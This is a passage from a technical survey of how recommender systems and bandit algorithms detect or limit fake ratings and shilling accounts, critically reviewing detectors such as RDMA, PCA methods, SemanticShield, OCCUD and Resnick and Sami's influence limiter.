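They also show that trusting a dishonest rater leaves a bias that more data can't remove, while distrusting an honest one only wastes data. This favours a strict standard for deciding which feedback to trust. But the honest raters in their model all report the same underlying value. If honest customers disagree, excluding some of them can also bias the average.

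### From poisoning to injection

Secure-ETC should also work against injected records, because it learns only from verified rewards. A fake record has no effect unless the attacker can pass it off as verified. The same is true of the pseudocode for Secure-UCB, since its formulas use the fixed horizon T instead of the current round number, which injected records could increase. This follows from how the algorithms work, but Rangi and colleagues prove their theorems only for poisoning.

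Secure-BARBAR's bound is less certain to hold when records are injected. A weak poisoner wastes effort on arms that the algorithm does not draw, but an injected record counts whether or not the algorithm has just drawn its arm. The part of the bound that depends on C is therefore unproven in this case. The limits around the verified average would still hold, so the T/√B part may hold too, as long as injected records do not count as rounds.

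In some theoretical models, each fake user counts as one corrupted round. *Online Learning to Rank under Corruption* (2025) credits this approach to Golrezaei and colleagues and relates its own model to it. The approach fits an attacker who opens the app and rates what it shows, but not one who can add records on any arm at any time.

The proof that log T verifications are necessary does not carry over directly either, because its attacker erases genuine rewards, which an injector cannot do. Ghasemi and Crowley's setting is closer, since their dishonest raters leave the honest scores intact. They argue that without audits, every algorithm has regret proportional to T when honest raters are a minority on some subject. As printed, their proof gives the dishonest raters the same scores whichever option is better, which would let an algorithm work out which one is.

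Suppose 40 of 100 raters honestly prefer restaurant A, 40 dishonestly claim to prefer B, and the other 20 dishonestly give both the same score. The platform would see exactly the same ratings if B were better, the raters who chose B were honest, and those who chose A were lying, so it can't tell from the ratings alone which restaurant is better. Someone who can inject enough fake ratings could probably create the same ambiguity, although the platform's log of what it displayed might resolve it.

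Injection makes verification simpler in that a check doesn't have to reveal the true reward. Rangi and colleagues leave open what an algorithm can achieve when a check shows only whether a reward is false. An injector leaves genuine records unaltered, so a record that passes such a check already contains the true reward. But a check on a fake record yields no usable rating. Only 18% of the attacked newcomer's records are genuine, so finding 15 genuine ratings would take about 80 checks on average. The platform could avoid most checks on fake records by checking only ratings that match its own displays.

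## Can fake accounts be recognised by their rating profiles?

Checking ratings against trusted observations is expensive, so platforms also look for the accounts behind the fakes. An account's profile is the set of all its ratings. In a shilling attack, an attacker injects accounts with invented profiles. Each account rates the target item and usually some other items, called fillers, to look ordinary. A profile of thirty ratings can show that an account is fake even if each rating is unremarkable on its own.

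Rating profiles can't reveal an attacker who posts each fake rating from a new account. All the tests below used recommenders that learn from complete profiles, mostly by collaborative filtering. None involved a bandit, which would have to identify dishonest users while it is still learning.

### Deviation from the average

Chirita, Nejdl and Zamfir (2005) proposed several measures of how malicious users rate, and an algorithm that uses them to keep suspicious profiles out of the recommendations. The best known is rating deviation from mean agreement, or RDMA:

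RDMA = (1/n) Σ |r − r̄| / N

Here n is the number of items the account has rated, r is its rating of an item, r̄ is the item's average rating, and N is the number of ratings the item has. Dividing by N gives disagreement more weight on items with few ratings, where one account has the most influence.

Suppose an account rates 20 films, of which 19 are well known and have 400 ratings each. The account's rating of each well-known film differs from the film's average by 0.8 stars. The last film has ten ratings averaging two stars, and the account gives it five. Each well-known film adds 0.8/400 = 0.002 to the sum, and the obscure one adds 3/10 = 0.3. Dividing the sum by 20 gives the account an RDMA of 0.017. This is more than eight times the score of an account that rated only well-known films, but an honest fan of the obscure film who gave the same ratings would get the same score.

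After a large attack, RDMA can also make honest accounts look more suspicious than fake ones. Suppose every account has rated only the newcomer restaurant, with a 0 or a 1. After 1,526 zeros, the restaurant's average is 0.13, so an honest 1 is much further from the average than a fake 0. The honest customer's RDMA is then almost seven times that of a fake account.

### Correlation between accounts

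Bhaskar Mehta and Wolfgang Nejdl instead compared accounts with one another. They used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few patterns that explain most of the variation in a table of numbers. In film ratings, these patterns roughly correspond to shared tastes, such as liking action films and disliking romances. The method standardises the ratings, calculates how strongly each pair of accounts varies together, and extracts the leading patterns. It then measures how closely each account follows those patterns and flags a chosen number of those that follow them least.

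Early fake accounts were easy to recognise by their rating profiles because attackers generated them with a simple procedure. Attackers picked filler items at random and drew the ratings at random around an average, so the profiles lacked the shared tastes found among genuine users. Accounts generated by the same procedure also resembled one another, with the same number of filler items and the same extreme rating for the same target item.

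The method needs no examples of known fakes. Mehta (2007), in *Unsupervised Shilling Detection for Collaborative Filtering*, criticised earlier detectors for low precision and for needing a lot of training data. But someone still has to choose how many accounts to flag. If a platform flags 2% of its accounts when there is no attack, every flagged account is genuine. The people most likely to be flagged wrongly are those who have rated very little or whose tastes few others share, since they don't follow the leading patterns either.

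Detectors that combined several measures still had weaknesses. *Detecting Abnormal Profiles in Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems* (Yang, 2015) reviewed a decade of these detectors. Some failed when fake accounts rated few items, some mistook genuine profiles for fakes, and one had low precision when fakes were rare. Yang's own detector combined twelve measures of how an account rates, including RDMA, with eight measures of which items it rates, such as the share of unpopular items.

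### The RecAD comparison

In *RecAD*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2023) tested six detectors on fake profiles from five attacks. Two of the attacks build profiles from simple recipes, and three generate them with neural networks. DegreeSAD, CoDetector and BayesDetector learn from accounts already labelled as genuine or fake, while SemiSAD needs only a few such labels. PCASelectUser is Mehta and Nejdl's method. FAP starts from a few suspicious accounts or ratings and spreads suspicion to others through the items they share.

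The comparison gives precision and recall separately for genuine and fake accounts. Recall for fake accounts is the detection rate, and the false rejection rate is 100% minus the recall for genuine accounts. The ranges below cover all five attacks, except for FAP, where they cover only the three neural attacks.

| Detector | Genuine accounts: precision | Genuine accounts: recall | Fake accounts: precision | Fake accounts: recall |
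|---|---|---|---|---|
| DegreeSAD | 78% | 84–85% | 72% | 63% |
| CoDetector | 89–91% | 86–89% | 80–84% | 84–86% |
| BayesDetector | 94–95% | 94–95% | 90–92% | 90–91% |
| SemiSAD | 89–92% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| PCASelectUser | 95% | 98–99% | 0–17% | 0–6% |
| FAP | 96–97% | 99–100% | 53–100% | 18–34% |

SemiSAD accepted every account as genuine, so it found no fakes. Wang and colleagues explain that the attack budget left it with too little data to learn from. Because 89–92% of the accounts in its test were genuine, its overall accuracy was still 89–92%. If only 1% of accounts were fake, its accuracy would be 99%, while BayesDetector, which catches nine fakes in ten, would score about 95%, so anyone choosing by accuracy would pick SemiSAD.

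The six rows are not fully comparable, because the share of fake accounts differed between tests. The precision and recall figures imply that about 40% of accounts were fake in the tests of the three detectors that learn from labels, and about 5% in the tests of PCASelectUser and FAP. BayesDetector's high precision depends on the large share of fakes in its test. If only 1% of accounts were fake and its error rates stayed the same, its precision would be about 14%, so about six of every seven accounts it flagged would be genuine.

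DegreeSAD's detection rate also varied by only half a percentage point across five very different attacks. This may be because most of the fakes in its test came from a source other than those attacks, but the paper does not name the dataset used for these results.

PCASelectUser flagged about a third as many accounts as there were fakes, so it could not have caught more than a third of them. Surprisingly, though, it caught none from the two simple attacks, which should be the easiest for it to detect. In the printed results for those two attacks, FAP rejected 70% of genuine accounts in one case and 34% in the other, but these results contain at least one error. The F1 score for fakes from the random attack is printed as 0.967, which is impossible with a precision of 0.920 and a recall of 0.647, because an F1 score always lies between the two.

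Wang and colleagues also checked how recommendations changed after PCASelectUser removed the accounts it flagged. For two of the attacks, the target item ranked higher with the filter than without it. The filter had removed some genuine users and left nearly all the fake ones. The random attack did not raise the target's ranking even without the filter, so catching its fake accounts would not have prevented any rise. Evaluations of a detector should therefore consider its effect on what users see as well as its error rates.

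### Graph-based detectors

A graph-based detector represents accounts and items as points and links each account to the items it has rated. It can look for patterns among many accounts, such as a group that all rated the same little-known items. *SemanticShield* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested three such detectors. CBS, short for "Catch the Black Sheep", is the method that RecAD calls FAP. GAGE turns each account's links into a list of numbers and clusters similar accounts to find groups that work together. DGA-MFCA combines several descriptions of an account's behaviour with signs that accounts are coordinating.

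The tests used film ratings from MovieLens, news-reading records from the MIND dataset, and clothing reviews from Amazon. The fake accounts numbered 1% of the genuine users and came from six attacks, two simple and four based on deep learning. The table gives average rates of detection and then of false rejection. Its last two rows show language-model audits.

| Detector | Films | News | Clothing |
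|---|---|---|---|
| PCA method | 21% / 16.8% | 34% / 44.2% | 26% / 31.7% |
| CBS | 95% / 1.6% | 86% / 1.7% | 77% / 1.8% |
| GAGE | 40% / 24.9% | 83% / 5.3% | 89% / 6.5% |
| DGA-MFCA | 59% / 10.1% | 81% / 17.1% | 65% / 7.7% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 93% / 0.7% | 86% / 1.0% | 92% / 2.3% |
| SemanticShield | 100% / 0.07% | 99% / 0.24% | 99.7% / 0.51% |

The averages combine very different results for different attacks. On films, GAGE caught every fake from one attack and none from three others, and it rejected at least 19% of genuine users in every case. The PCA method caught 53% and 75% of the fakes from the two simple attacks, but none from the four later ones.

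CBS was the most consistent of the older methods. It flagged about 2.5% of accounts in nearly every test, which suggests that its threshold was set to flag a fixed share of accounts. When 1% of accounts are fake, such a detector must flag at least 1.5% of genuine users even if it finds every fake. On the film data, CBS's precision was about 37%.

### Language-model audits

Unlike the older detectors, SemanticShield also uses the titles and descriptions of the items an account has interacted with, so it can check whether the selection makes sense for one person.

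The system works in two stages. In the first, two rules that need little computation pick out suspicious accounts. One uses PCA to flag any account that is too similar to another, and the other flags accounts with too large a share of unpopular items. The system accepts the remaining accounts as genuine.

In the second stage, a language model reads each flagged account's list of items and a description of how genuine users of that platform behave. Li and colleagues first used Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, to rate each account from 1 to 5, and counted those that scored below 3 as fake. They then trained a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to answer "real" or "fake", and called the result SemanticShield.

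The training rewarded correct verdicts, the required format and clearly numbered reasoning, and it penalised reasoning that contradicted the verdict. Missing a fake was penalised more than rejecting a genuine user. If the penalty were twice as large, the model would maximise its expected reward by calling an account fake whenever the probability that it was fake exceeded 40%, instead of 50%. The larger penalty makes the model more likely to catch fakes, but also more likely to reject genuine users.

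SemanticShield nevertheless had the lowest false rejection rates in the comparison. It had trained on fakes from the same six attacks, but it did almost as well on two attacks it had not trained on, catching 97–100% of the fakes and rejecting at most 0.51% of genuine users. When 1% of accounts are fake, the results in the table correspond to a precision of about 93% on films, 81% on news and 66% on clothing. If only 0.1% were fake, precision on clothing would be about 16%.

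Li and colleagues also measured how often an item a genuine user had chosen appeared in that user's top 50 recommendations. For news, the figure was 11.54% on clean data, 11.51% under attack and 11.50% after SemanticShield removed the accounts it flagged. Neither the attack nor the filter changed much for the average reader, but this measure does not show whether the target items still gained from the attack.

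### Newly generated profiles

Detectors can perform far worse on new attacks. *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tests five detectors on fake profiles from three earlier attacks and from the new attack it proposes. BaseDetect uses statistics of individual profiles, DHAGCN uses an account's neighbours in the graph, and PCASelectUsers is the PCA method described earlier. GAGE and MD-CBA look for groups. Across five datasets, the detectors caught 57–92% of the fakes from earlier attacks but only 26–35% of the new ones. Precision fell from 80–95% to 32–38%.

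Nguyen and colleagues do not report false rejection rates, but these can be calculated from their other figures. On the smaller MovieLens dataset, BaseDetect rejected about 5% of genuine accounts under PoisonRec, one of the earlier attacks, and about 58% under the new one. Against the new attack it caught 35% of the fakes, so it flagged genuine accounts more often than fake ones. If the fakes had merely blended in, it would have flagged both kinds of account equally often.

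The same calculation implies that a third to a half of the accounts in these tests were fake, although the paper describes attacks with fakes equal to 0.5–3% of users. The fall in detection is too large to dismiss, but the exact figures need an independent check. SemanticShield was not among the five detectors.

Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *IndirectAD*, tested Catch the Black Sheep on another new attack. The detector's best AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen fake account looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one, was 0.22. Guessing gives 0.5. Reversing the detector's scores would have given 0.78, but a platform would not know to reverse them.

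They also built a simple detector that checks how often each pair of items in a profile occurs together across the whole dataset. Its AUC was between 0.55 and 0.72. Even 0.72 is too low for automatic rejection. If the scores of genuine and fake accounts were normally distributed with the same spread, a threshold that rejected 1% of genuine accounts would catch only about 7% of fakes. Mao and colleagues do not claim that their attack would escape every detector. Some of these results are based on only five fake accounts.

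Three papers have tested Catch the Black Sheep, with very different results. In RecAD it caught 18–34% of the fakes from the neural attacks. Li and colleagues found average detection rates of 77–95%, and Mao and colleagues found it worse than guessing. The tests differed in their attacks, datasets and thresholds, so none of these figures is a reliable estimate of how well the method would work on a platform facing an unknown attacker.

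### How realistic are the tests?

Researchers generate the fake accounts themselves, which can leave clues that real attackers would not. Li and colleagues gave every fake account in a dataset the same number of interactions, based on the average for genuine users (about 166 in the film data). A model trained on such accounts could learn to recognise them by the number of interactions instead of the content. That number cannot explain the whole result, since Llama caught 93% of the fakes in the film data without this training.

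Like the tests of burst filters, these tests treat every original user as genuine. This is probably almost true for MovieLens, where nobody gains much by inflating a film's rating. But Amazon sellers have paid for reviews, so the clothing data may well contain fake accounts that are labelled genuine. If a detector rejects one of these accounts, the test counts it as a false rejection, and a detector trained on these data learns to accept similar accounts. SemanticShield's false rejection rate on clothing could therefore be partly due to errors in the labels.

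The recent tests cover only attacks that promote an item, not those that suppress one, which is a larger gap for anyone defending a bandit. Several of these studies record only whether a user interacted with an item, so their data cannot represent a low rating. SemanticShield receives a list of items without the scores, so an account that gave zeros to nine competing Thai restaurants might look like it belongs to someone who loves Thai food.

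### New users and unusual tastes

The published false rejection rates come mostly from active users. RecAD's experiments excluded users with fewer than ten interactions. For the clothing data, Li and colleagues kept only the 10,560 most active of about 2.5 million users to save computing time. A platform would also have to judge the other 99.6%, many of whom have reviewed only a few products.

Short profiles are hard to classify with the two rules in SemanticShield's first stage. Two people who have each rated only the same popular film have identical profiles, so the similarity rule flags both. The other rule uses the share of unpopular items, which varies widely in short profiles. Suppose unpopular items receive 5% of genuine ratings, and the rule flags accounts when at least half of their ratings are for such items. If ratings were independent, it would flag 5% of genuine users with one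 rating and about 10% of those with two, but only about one in 100 million of those with twenty. For the short profiles that are flagged, the language model then has to decide from one or two titles.

A detector's low overall false-positive rate can hide a much higher rate among new users. If a tenth of a platform's genuine users are new and the detector rejects 0.5% of all genuine users, it could be rejecting 5% of the new users and none of the others.

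A longer history doesn't clear people with unusual tastes. Someone who watches mostly obscure documentaries will keep triggering the rule on unpopular items. A language model may treat this person more fairly than RDMA would, since it can detect that the documentaries are related. It could have more trouble with a family account that mixes horror films with cartoons, or with a customer who buys presents for many different people.

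Rejecting these users also harms the items they like. Suppose four devoted fans give a documentary five stars and six other viewers give it three, for an average of 3.8. If the detector removes the fans for their unusual profiles, the average drops to 3.0, and the platform has suppressed the film even though nobody attacked it.

A platform could wait until an account has ten or twenty ratings before judging it. Counting the ratings in the meantime would let an attacker use new accounts freely, but ignoring them would leave every new customer without influence. The platform could compromise by giving these ratings less weight. To see how much harm any of these policies does, it would have to measure false rejections separately for new users and for those with rare tastes, using accounts it has good reason to believe are genuine, such as those with confirmed purchases.

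## Can a bandit identify dishonest users while it is still learning?

Offline detectors judge an account by its complete rating profile. A bandit has only a partial profile because it gets a user's feedback only on the arms it has shown them, and each answer affects what it shows next. A dishonest user can also answer honestly most of the time. In the doctoral thesis *Towards More Efficient, Robust, Instance-adaptive, and Generalizable Sequential Decision Making*, Wang (2025) still called online detection of malicious users an open research area. The work grew out of a bot-detection problem that collaborators at Adobe Research proposed.

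The thesis builds on a method from *Online Corrupted User Detection and Regret Minimization* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2023), which considers dishonest users who falsify their own rewards for the arms they see. Because this is reward poisoning by some of the users, the results don't carry over directly to injected records. Zeng and colleagues leave injection by several users to future work.

### Grouping users with similar tastes

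In this setting, the best arm depends on the user. As in matrix factorisation, the expected reward is the inner product of the user's preference vector and the arm's feature vector, both of length d. Users in the same group have the same preference vector, but the algorithm has to discover the groups. Dishonest users also belong to groups, since they imitate ordinary users most of the time.

The recommendation algorithm, RCLUB-WCU, starts with a link between every pair of users. When a user arrives, the algorithm treats everyone connected to that user, directly or through others, as one group. It estimates the group's preference vector from all the members' feedback and shows the arm with the highest UCB index. After receiving the reward, it updates its estimate for that user and cuts the user's link to anyone whose estimate now differs too much from the user's own.

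The permitted difference shrinks as two users gather records. Each user contributes an amount proportional to √((1 + ln(1 + n)) / (1 + n)), where n is the user's number of records. The square root is 0.56 after ten records and 0.09 after 1,000. A further allowance for false rewards makes a few lies less likely to split a group.

When RCLUB-WCU has little data on how a user responds to a kind of item, it also gives that user's records about such items less weight. Wang and colleagues argue that these records are probably corrupted, but the weight doesn't depend on the reward, so a true and a false answer about the same item count equally. The weights help by limiting how far false answers can move an estimate.

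### How OCCUD flags a user

The detector, OCCUD, keeps a second estimate of each user's preferences, calculated from the same records without the weights. An honest user's plain estimate should be close to the robust estimate for the group. False answers pull a dishonest user's plain estimate away, while the weights and the other members' feedback keep the group's estimate steadier. OCCUD flags a user when the distance between the two exceeds

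threshold = (E(user) + √λ) / √I(user) + (E(group) + √λ + αC) / √I(group)

where

E = √( d · log(1 + n/(λd)) + 2 log(1/δ) )

The first fraction allows for chance errors in the user's plain estimate, and the second for errors in the group's. E allows for noisy rewards. It grows slowly with the number of records, n, and is larger when the chosen probability of error, δ, is smaller. The constant λ pulls estimates towards zero when data are scarce, and √λ allows for the resulting bias. The term αC allows for the harm dishonest members can do to the group's estimate, where C is the corruption budget and α controls the weights.

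The quantity I measures how much data the records contain on the aspect of taste they cover least. It is the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the features of the items shown. If someone has rated a thousand pizzerias and one sushi bar, I is small and the threshold is high, because their taste in sushi is still uncertain.

OCCUD recalculates its list of suspected users every round, so a mistaken flag can disappear. The published RCLUB-WCU algorithm does not use this list to make recommendations, so its low regret is evidence for the grouping and the weights, but not for removing the users OCCUD flags.

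### What the guarantee covers

Wang and colleagues' theorem is that once RCLUB-WCU has learned the groups correctly, any user OCCUD flags is dishonest with probability at least 1 − 5δ, which would be a guarantee about precision. Their proof instead shows that OCCUD flags any given honest user with probability at most 5δ. They treat the two as equivalent by contraposition, which does not work for probabilities.

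With δ = 0.01, the proven result allows a false rejection rate of up to 5%. Among 900 honest and 100 dishonest users, OCCUD could therefore flag 45 honest users on average. If it also caught half of the dishonest users, 53% of the flagged users would be dishonest, so the proof does not guarantee that 95% of them are. The real false rejection rate may be much lower, since bounds of this kind are usually conservative.

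It also does not guarantee that OCCUD will find every dishonest user, because a user whose false answers are few or mild enough can stay below the threshold indefinitely.

The theorem also provides little information about the early rounds, when the groups are still uncertain. For 1,000 users, 50 dimensions and δ = 0.01, the paper's formula guarantees reliable groups only after at least 2.9 billion rounds. The paper's experiments lasted a million rounds, so the guarantee doesn't cover them, though the algorithm may well find the groups much sooner.

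The guarantee also requires a minimum distance between the groups' preference vectors and identical preferences within each group. Real customers differ even when their tastes are similar. Because OCCUD's threshold shrinks as records accumulate, it may eventually flag an honest customer whose true preferences differ slightly from the group's. Loyal customers would be the most exposed to this error because they have the most records.

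The platform must also know C. If it doesn't, Wang and colleagues suggest using √T, which is 1,000 for a million rounds. The false rewards in their synthetic test added up to about 2,000, so √T would have been too low even in that test.

### The experiments

Each test ran for a million rounds. During the first 20,000, every dishonest user's expected reward had its sign flipped, and afterwards these users behaved normally. In the synthetic test, each of the 100 dishonest users gave about 20 false answers, which together made up 0.2% of all records. Flipping the sign also distorts feedback more than a valid rating could. It changed a typical reward of 0.5 to −0.5, whereas the lowest rating on a scale from 0 to 1 would change it only to 0.

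The results are AUC values, for which 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

| Dataset | Users | Share dishonest | AUC after 200,000 rounds | After 600,000 | After 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 1,000 | 10% | 0.599 | 0.777 | 0.855 |
| MovieLens | 1,000 | 10% | 0.65 | 0.785 | 0.85 |
| Amazon | 1,400 | 3.5% | 0.639 | 0.761 | 0.840 |
| Yelp | 2,000 | 30.9% | 0.452 | 0.502 | 0.628 |

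A simpler detector that compared each user's robust estimate with the group's had a final score between 0.49 and 0.52 on all four datasets. The plain estimate therefore matters, because the weights hide some of the evidence of lying.

Wang and colleagues conclude from the 0.855 that OCCUD can identify most of the dishonest users, but it would also reject many honest ones. If the scores of honest and dishonest users were normally distributed with the same spread, catching 80% of the dishonest users would mean rejecting about 26% of the honest ones in the synthetic data and about 65% on Yelp. Under the same assumption, a platform that rejected only 1% of honest users would catch about 20% of the dishonest ones in the synthetic data and 3% on Yelp.

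AUC also measures only how well the detector ranks users and doesn't depend on the threshold. With λ = 1, δ = 0.01 and the paper's recommended α, the threshold in the synthetic test would still be at least 3.6 after a million rounds. Two preference vectors in this model are at most 2 apart, so OCCUD would probably flag almost nobody at that threshold. A platform would have to choose a lower threshold, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

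### Where the labels came from

The three real datasets provided preferences, but the dishonest behaviour was artificial in every test. Wang and colleagues converted ratings above three stars to 1 and the rest to 0, and derived preference and item vectors from the result. They then flipped the rewards of users labelled dishonest, as in the synthetic test.

MovieLens has no labels for dishonest users, so the researchers chose which users to treat as dishonest. The experiment therefore tests whether OCCUD can find planted false answers among people with realistic film tastes.

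In the Amazon data, reviewers counted as honest if more than 80% of the votes on their reviews were "helpful", and as dishonest if fewer than 20% were. These labels can be wrong, because an honest reviewer may be unhelpful or hold unpopular opinions. They also leave out everyone between 20% and 80%, the ambiguous cases that a platform would have to decide. The result rests on only about 49 dishonest users.

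The paper calls the Yelp labels true labels, but they come from the site's own review filter. There are two possible explanations for the poor result on Yelp, and the paper tests neither. Yelp had the most dishonest users, which may have made the groups' estimates less reliable. It also had the most users overall, so each had only about 500 records, compared with 1,000 in the synthetic test.

Wang and colleagues compare OCCUD's results on Amazon and Yelp with those of recent offline detectors. Those detectors identify accounts from their actual behaviour, whereas OCCUD was tested on finding rewards that the researchers had flipped, so similar AUC values do not show similar ability.

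### The delay between harm and detection

The first AUC reading came 180,000 rounds after the last false answer, so the experiments don't show whether OCCUD could have identified any dishonest users during the attack. By the time the AUC reached 0.855, about 98% of each dishonest user's records were honest.

Detection improved during this time, which is surprising because honest answers dilute the evidence. If the items shown stay equally varied, the false answers shift a dishonest user's plain estimate by about 0.2 after 200,000 rounds, but by only 0.04 after a million. The groups may have become more accurate, giving OCCUD a better standard of comparison. Or most of the false answers may have concerned items that the bandit rarely showed later, so honest answers did not correct them. The paper doesn't separate these effects.

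A bandit that logs who submitted each reward could still recover after late detection. In the running example, it could remove the flagged accounts' zeros, recalculate the new restaurant's index and show the restaurant again. But the restaurant would already have lost customers in the meantime. If the platform removed everything those accounts had submitted, it would also lose their honest ratings.

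The sooner a bandit reacts to suspected dishonesty, the weaker its evidence. *Robust Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits* (2020) studies this trade-off for learners that recommend arms to one another, some maliciously. An honest learner tries a recommended arm and temporarily blocks the sender if the arm performs poorly. Blocks are short at first, so honest learners blocked by mistake can soon return, but later blocks last long enough to stop malicious learners that keep recommending bad arms. According to *Robust Multi-Agent Bandits Over Undirected Graphs* (2022), a single malicious learner can cancel the benefit of sharing recommendations if learners don't use blocking.

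Temporary blocks make sense when the evidence is uncertain, but a restaurant app can't copy this scheme directly. The honest learners can check each recommendation against their own rewards, but the app would need trusted ratings to do so. The 2020 paper suggests that some harm is unavoidable, because malicious learners can behave honestly until late in the run.

*CoSimRec* (2026) offers a way to measure, in simulation, the harm that late detection allows, which AUC does not measure. It runs a recommender with and without coordinated accounts, keeping the users, items and random seed the same. The difference between the runs is the extra exposure the coordinated accounts gained for their target content. This gain was near zero when the recommender chose items at random, but positive in some settings where recommendations depended on feedback. Repeating the comparison with a detector that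 starts at different times would show how much extra exposure each delay allows.

### Choosing items to test users

OCCUD gets its evidence from ordinary recommendations. *Interactive System-wise Anomaly Detection* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduces InterSAD, which instead tries to choose items that honest users respond to in much the same way, so that unusual responses stand out and dishonest users should be easier to find.

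In InterSAD, one neural network chooses the items, and another summarises each user's session as a list of numbers. The first network learns to choose items that bring these summaries as close as possible to their average. A standard anomaly detector then flags users whose clicks differ from the rest. The method needs no labelled fakes, but it assumes that most users are honest.

The test used VirtualTaobao, a simulator of shoppers on the Chinese site Taobao. Of 10,000 simulated users, 1% were dishonest and gave false clicks on 0.5%, 1% or 1.5% of items. InterSAD's AUC was at least 0.9975 in all three cases, compared with 0.70–0.82 for standard detectors that used clicks on random items. A method that compared users' average click rates reached only 0.54–0.63, probably because a few false clicks hardly change the average.

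The results at the lowest rate of false clicks, 0.5%, are hard to interpret. Each user saw 200 items, so dishonest users gave one false answer on average. If the false answers had been spread at random, about 37% of dishonest users would have given none, and no detector could have achieved an AUC above about 0.82. The false clicks must have followed some other pattern, or InterSAD must have shown the affected items unusually often, but the paper does not explain which.

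InterSAD chooses 200 items per user to make responses consistent, not to match each person's tastes, so an app might lose many customers before completing the test. The experiment did not measure this loss. A dishonest user could also give the expected answer on items that nearly everyone agrees about and lie only about the restaurant they want to suppress. InterSAD is unlikely to include that restaurant in the test if honest customers disagree about it.

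### When honest users are in the minority

*Online Influence Maximization with Semi-Bandit Feedback under Corruptions* (2024) adopts the weighted estimates from these methods but not the detector. Ghasemi and Crowley address the case where most raters are dishonest, which OCCUD's comparison with the group handles poorly.

Their simulation had two honest raters, three who lied in about half of all situations, and five who gave nearly the top score to everything. Using the median score did worse than an ordinary bandit, because the median rater was dishonest too. With occasional audits, their algorithm learned to trust the two honest raters and almost ignore the five who praised everything. It weighted the part-time liars differently depending on the situation, which a single trust score per user could not do. The algorithm failed to learn when to trust each rater if audits covered less than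 about 1% of rounds.

In every round of this simulation, all ten raters scored the same choice, so each audit could test all of them. A restaurant app usually gets feedback from only one customer per recommendation, so it would need many more audits to learn as much about each account.

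## Should suspicious feedback be deleted or given less weight?

Deleting feedback forces a platform to make a yes-or-no decision on evidence that is often weak. Ghasemi and Crowley's algorithm avoids this by giving each rater a weight, but it needs audits to set the weights. An older method, the influence limiter, sets them without audits by checking how well each person's ratings predicted what other users later thought. Paul Resnick and Rahul Sami introduced it in 2007 to protect collaborative filtering from attackers who inject fake accounts. Their 2008 paper, *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, summarises the method and a theorem about what honest raters lose under it.

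### How the influence limiter works

The limiter works separately for each person who receives recommendations, or for each group that receives the same ones. Other people's ratings of an item arrive one at a time, and each changes the system's prediction of the recipient's rating. When the recipient rates the item, the system calculates how much each earlier rating reduced or increased the prediction's error. A rater's reputation is a small starting amount, plus all these reductions, minus the increases. On the next item, the limiter scales down the rater's effect on the prediction so that it can't increase the error by more than the rater's reputation.

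The starting amount is c/n, where n is the number of fake accounts the platform wants to withstand and c is the total damage it will accept. No account can do more than c/n net damage over its lifetime, so n fake accounts can do at most c in total across all items. Resnick and Sami call such a system (n, c)-robust. Unlike a comparison with the majority, the bound does not depend on what share of raters are honest.

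Suppose ratings run from 0 to 1, the error is the squared difference, n is 1,000 and c is 0.1, so every account starts with a reputation of 0.0001. The system predicts 0.5 for a film, and a new rater's opinion would raise this to 0.9. If the recipient gave the film a 0, the squared error would be 0.81 instead of 0.25, an increase of 0.56. The limiter therefore lets the new rater raise the prediction by only about 0.0001. If the recipient gives the film a 1, the error falls by almost 0.0001 and the rater's reputation nearly doubles. After 14 correct ratings of this kind, the reputation exceeds 0.56 and the rater's opinion counts in full.

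Now suppose the system predicts 0.7 for a film the recipient would rate 1. If 1,000 new fake accounts rate the film 0, they can increase the squared error from 0.09 to at most 0.19, so the prediction can fall no lower than 0.56. In a plain average with 346 genuine ratings, the same accounts would lower it to 0.18.

Fake accounts can't gain reputation by copying what the system already predicts, because a rating that leaves the prediction unchanged earns nothing. An attacker has to improve the recommendations before gaining influence. Resnick and Sami point out that the best way to maximize influence is to rate honestly.

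However, the limit applies to net damage, so an attacker can build up reputation on many items and use it to attack one. The account with 14 correct ratings could cause an error of 0.56 on a single film, and the recipient would still have gained overall. The limit would therefore do little to protect a restaurant whose rival had reviewed other places honestly for a year in order to lie about that restaurant.

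The limiter also counts only the immediate change in a prediction. A fake rating could distort later predictions without reducing its author's reputation, and Resnick and Sami consider this a greater danger in recommenders than in the prediction markets that inspired the method. The method also needs the recipient to rate the item eventually, which may not happen with a bandit. If fake ratings stop UCB from showing a restaurant, the recipient may never try it, and the fake accounts would then keep their reputation. Resnick and Sami list selection bias among the problems they leave open.

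### Why resisting manipulation discards genuine information

The new rater in the example was right about 14 films but had almost no influence on most of those predictions. Resnick and Sami proved in 2007 that the limiter discards a limited amount of information from each genuine rater, at most of order log(n/c) over all their ratings. Because this limit is logarithmic, a platform that prepares for a million fake accounts instead of 1,000 makes honest newcomers wait only about ten more ratings before they gain influence.

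Resnick and Sami proved in 2008 that no other method can do fundamentally better than their influence limiter. They call a recommender (n, c)-robust if n fake identities can do at most c damage to its predictions. Any such recommender must, in the worst case, discard information of order log(n/c) from each genuine rater, whether it deletes suspicious ratings or gives them less weight.

The proof uses fake accounts that guess at random. In a simplified version, 1,000 accounts guess whether the recipient will like each of ten films. About half are right about the first film, a quarter are right about the first two, and roughly one account is right about all ten. A genuine expert is also right about all ten, so the system cannot distinguish the two by their ratings.

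If the system gives full influence to everyone with k correct ratings in a row, about 1,000/2^k of the 1,000 guessers will qualify. If full influence lets a rater move a prediction from 0.5 to 0.9 or 0.1, the next rating from each guesser who qualifies increases the squared error by 0.16 on average. To keep the total expected increase below 0.1, k must be at least 11, so the expert also needs 11 correct ratings before gaining full influence. Doubling the number of guessers adds one film to the wait, which is why the wait grows with the logarithm of their number. If the attacker can create unlimited accounts, some guessers will have a perfect record however long the system waits, so a robust recommender would have to ignore everyone.

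The price of an account therefore affects how soon a platform can trust honest newcomers. Viswanath and colleagues found that new Twitter accounts cost nine cents each, so 1,000 would cost $90 and a million $90,000.

### Training on suspected accounts at reduced weight

A recommender can also learn the weights from examples of fake accounts. GraphRfi, which predicts ratings with a neural network, estimates the probability that each account is genuine. During training it minimises the average of

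P(genuine) × (predicted rating − actual rating)²

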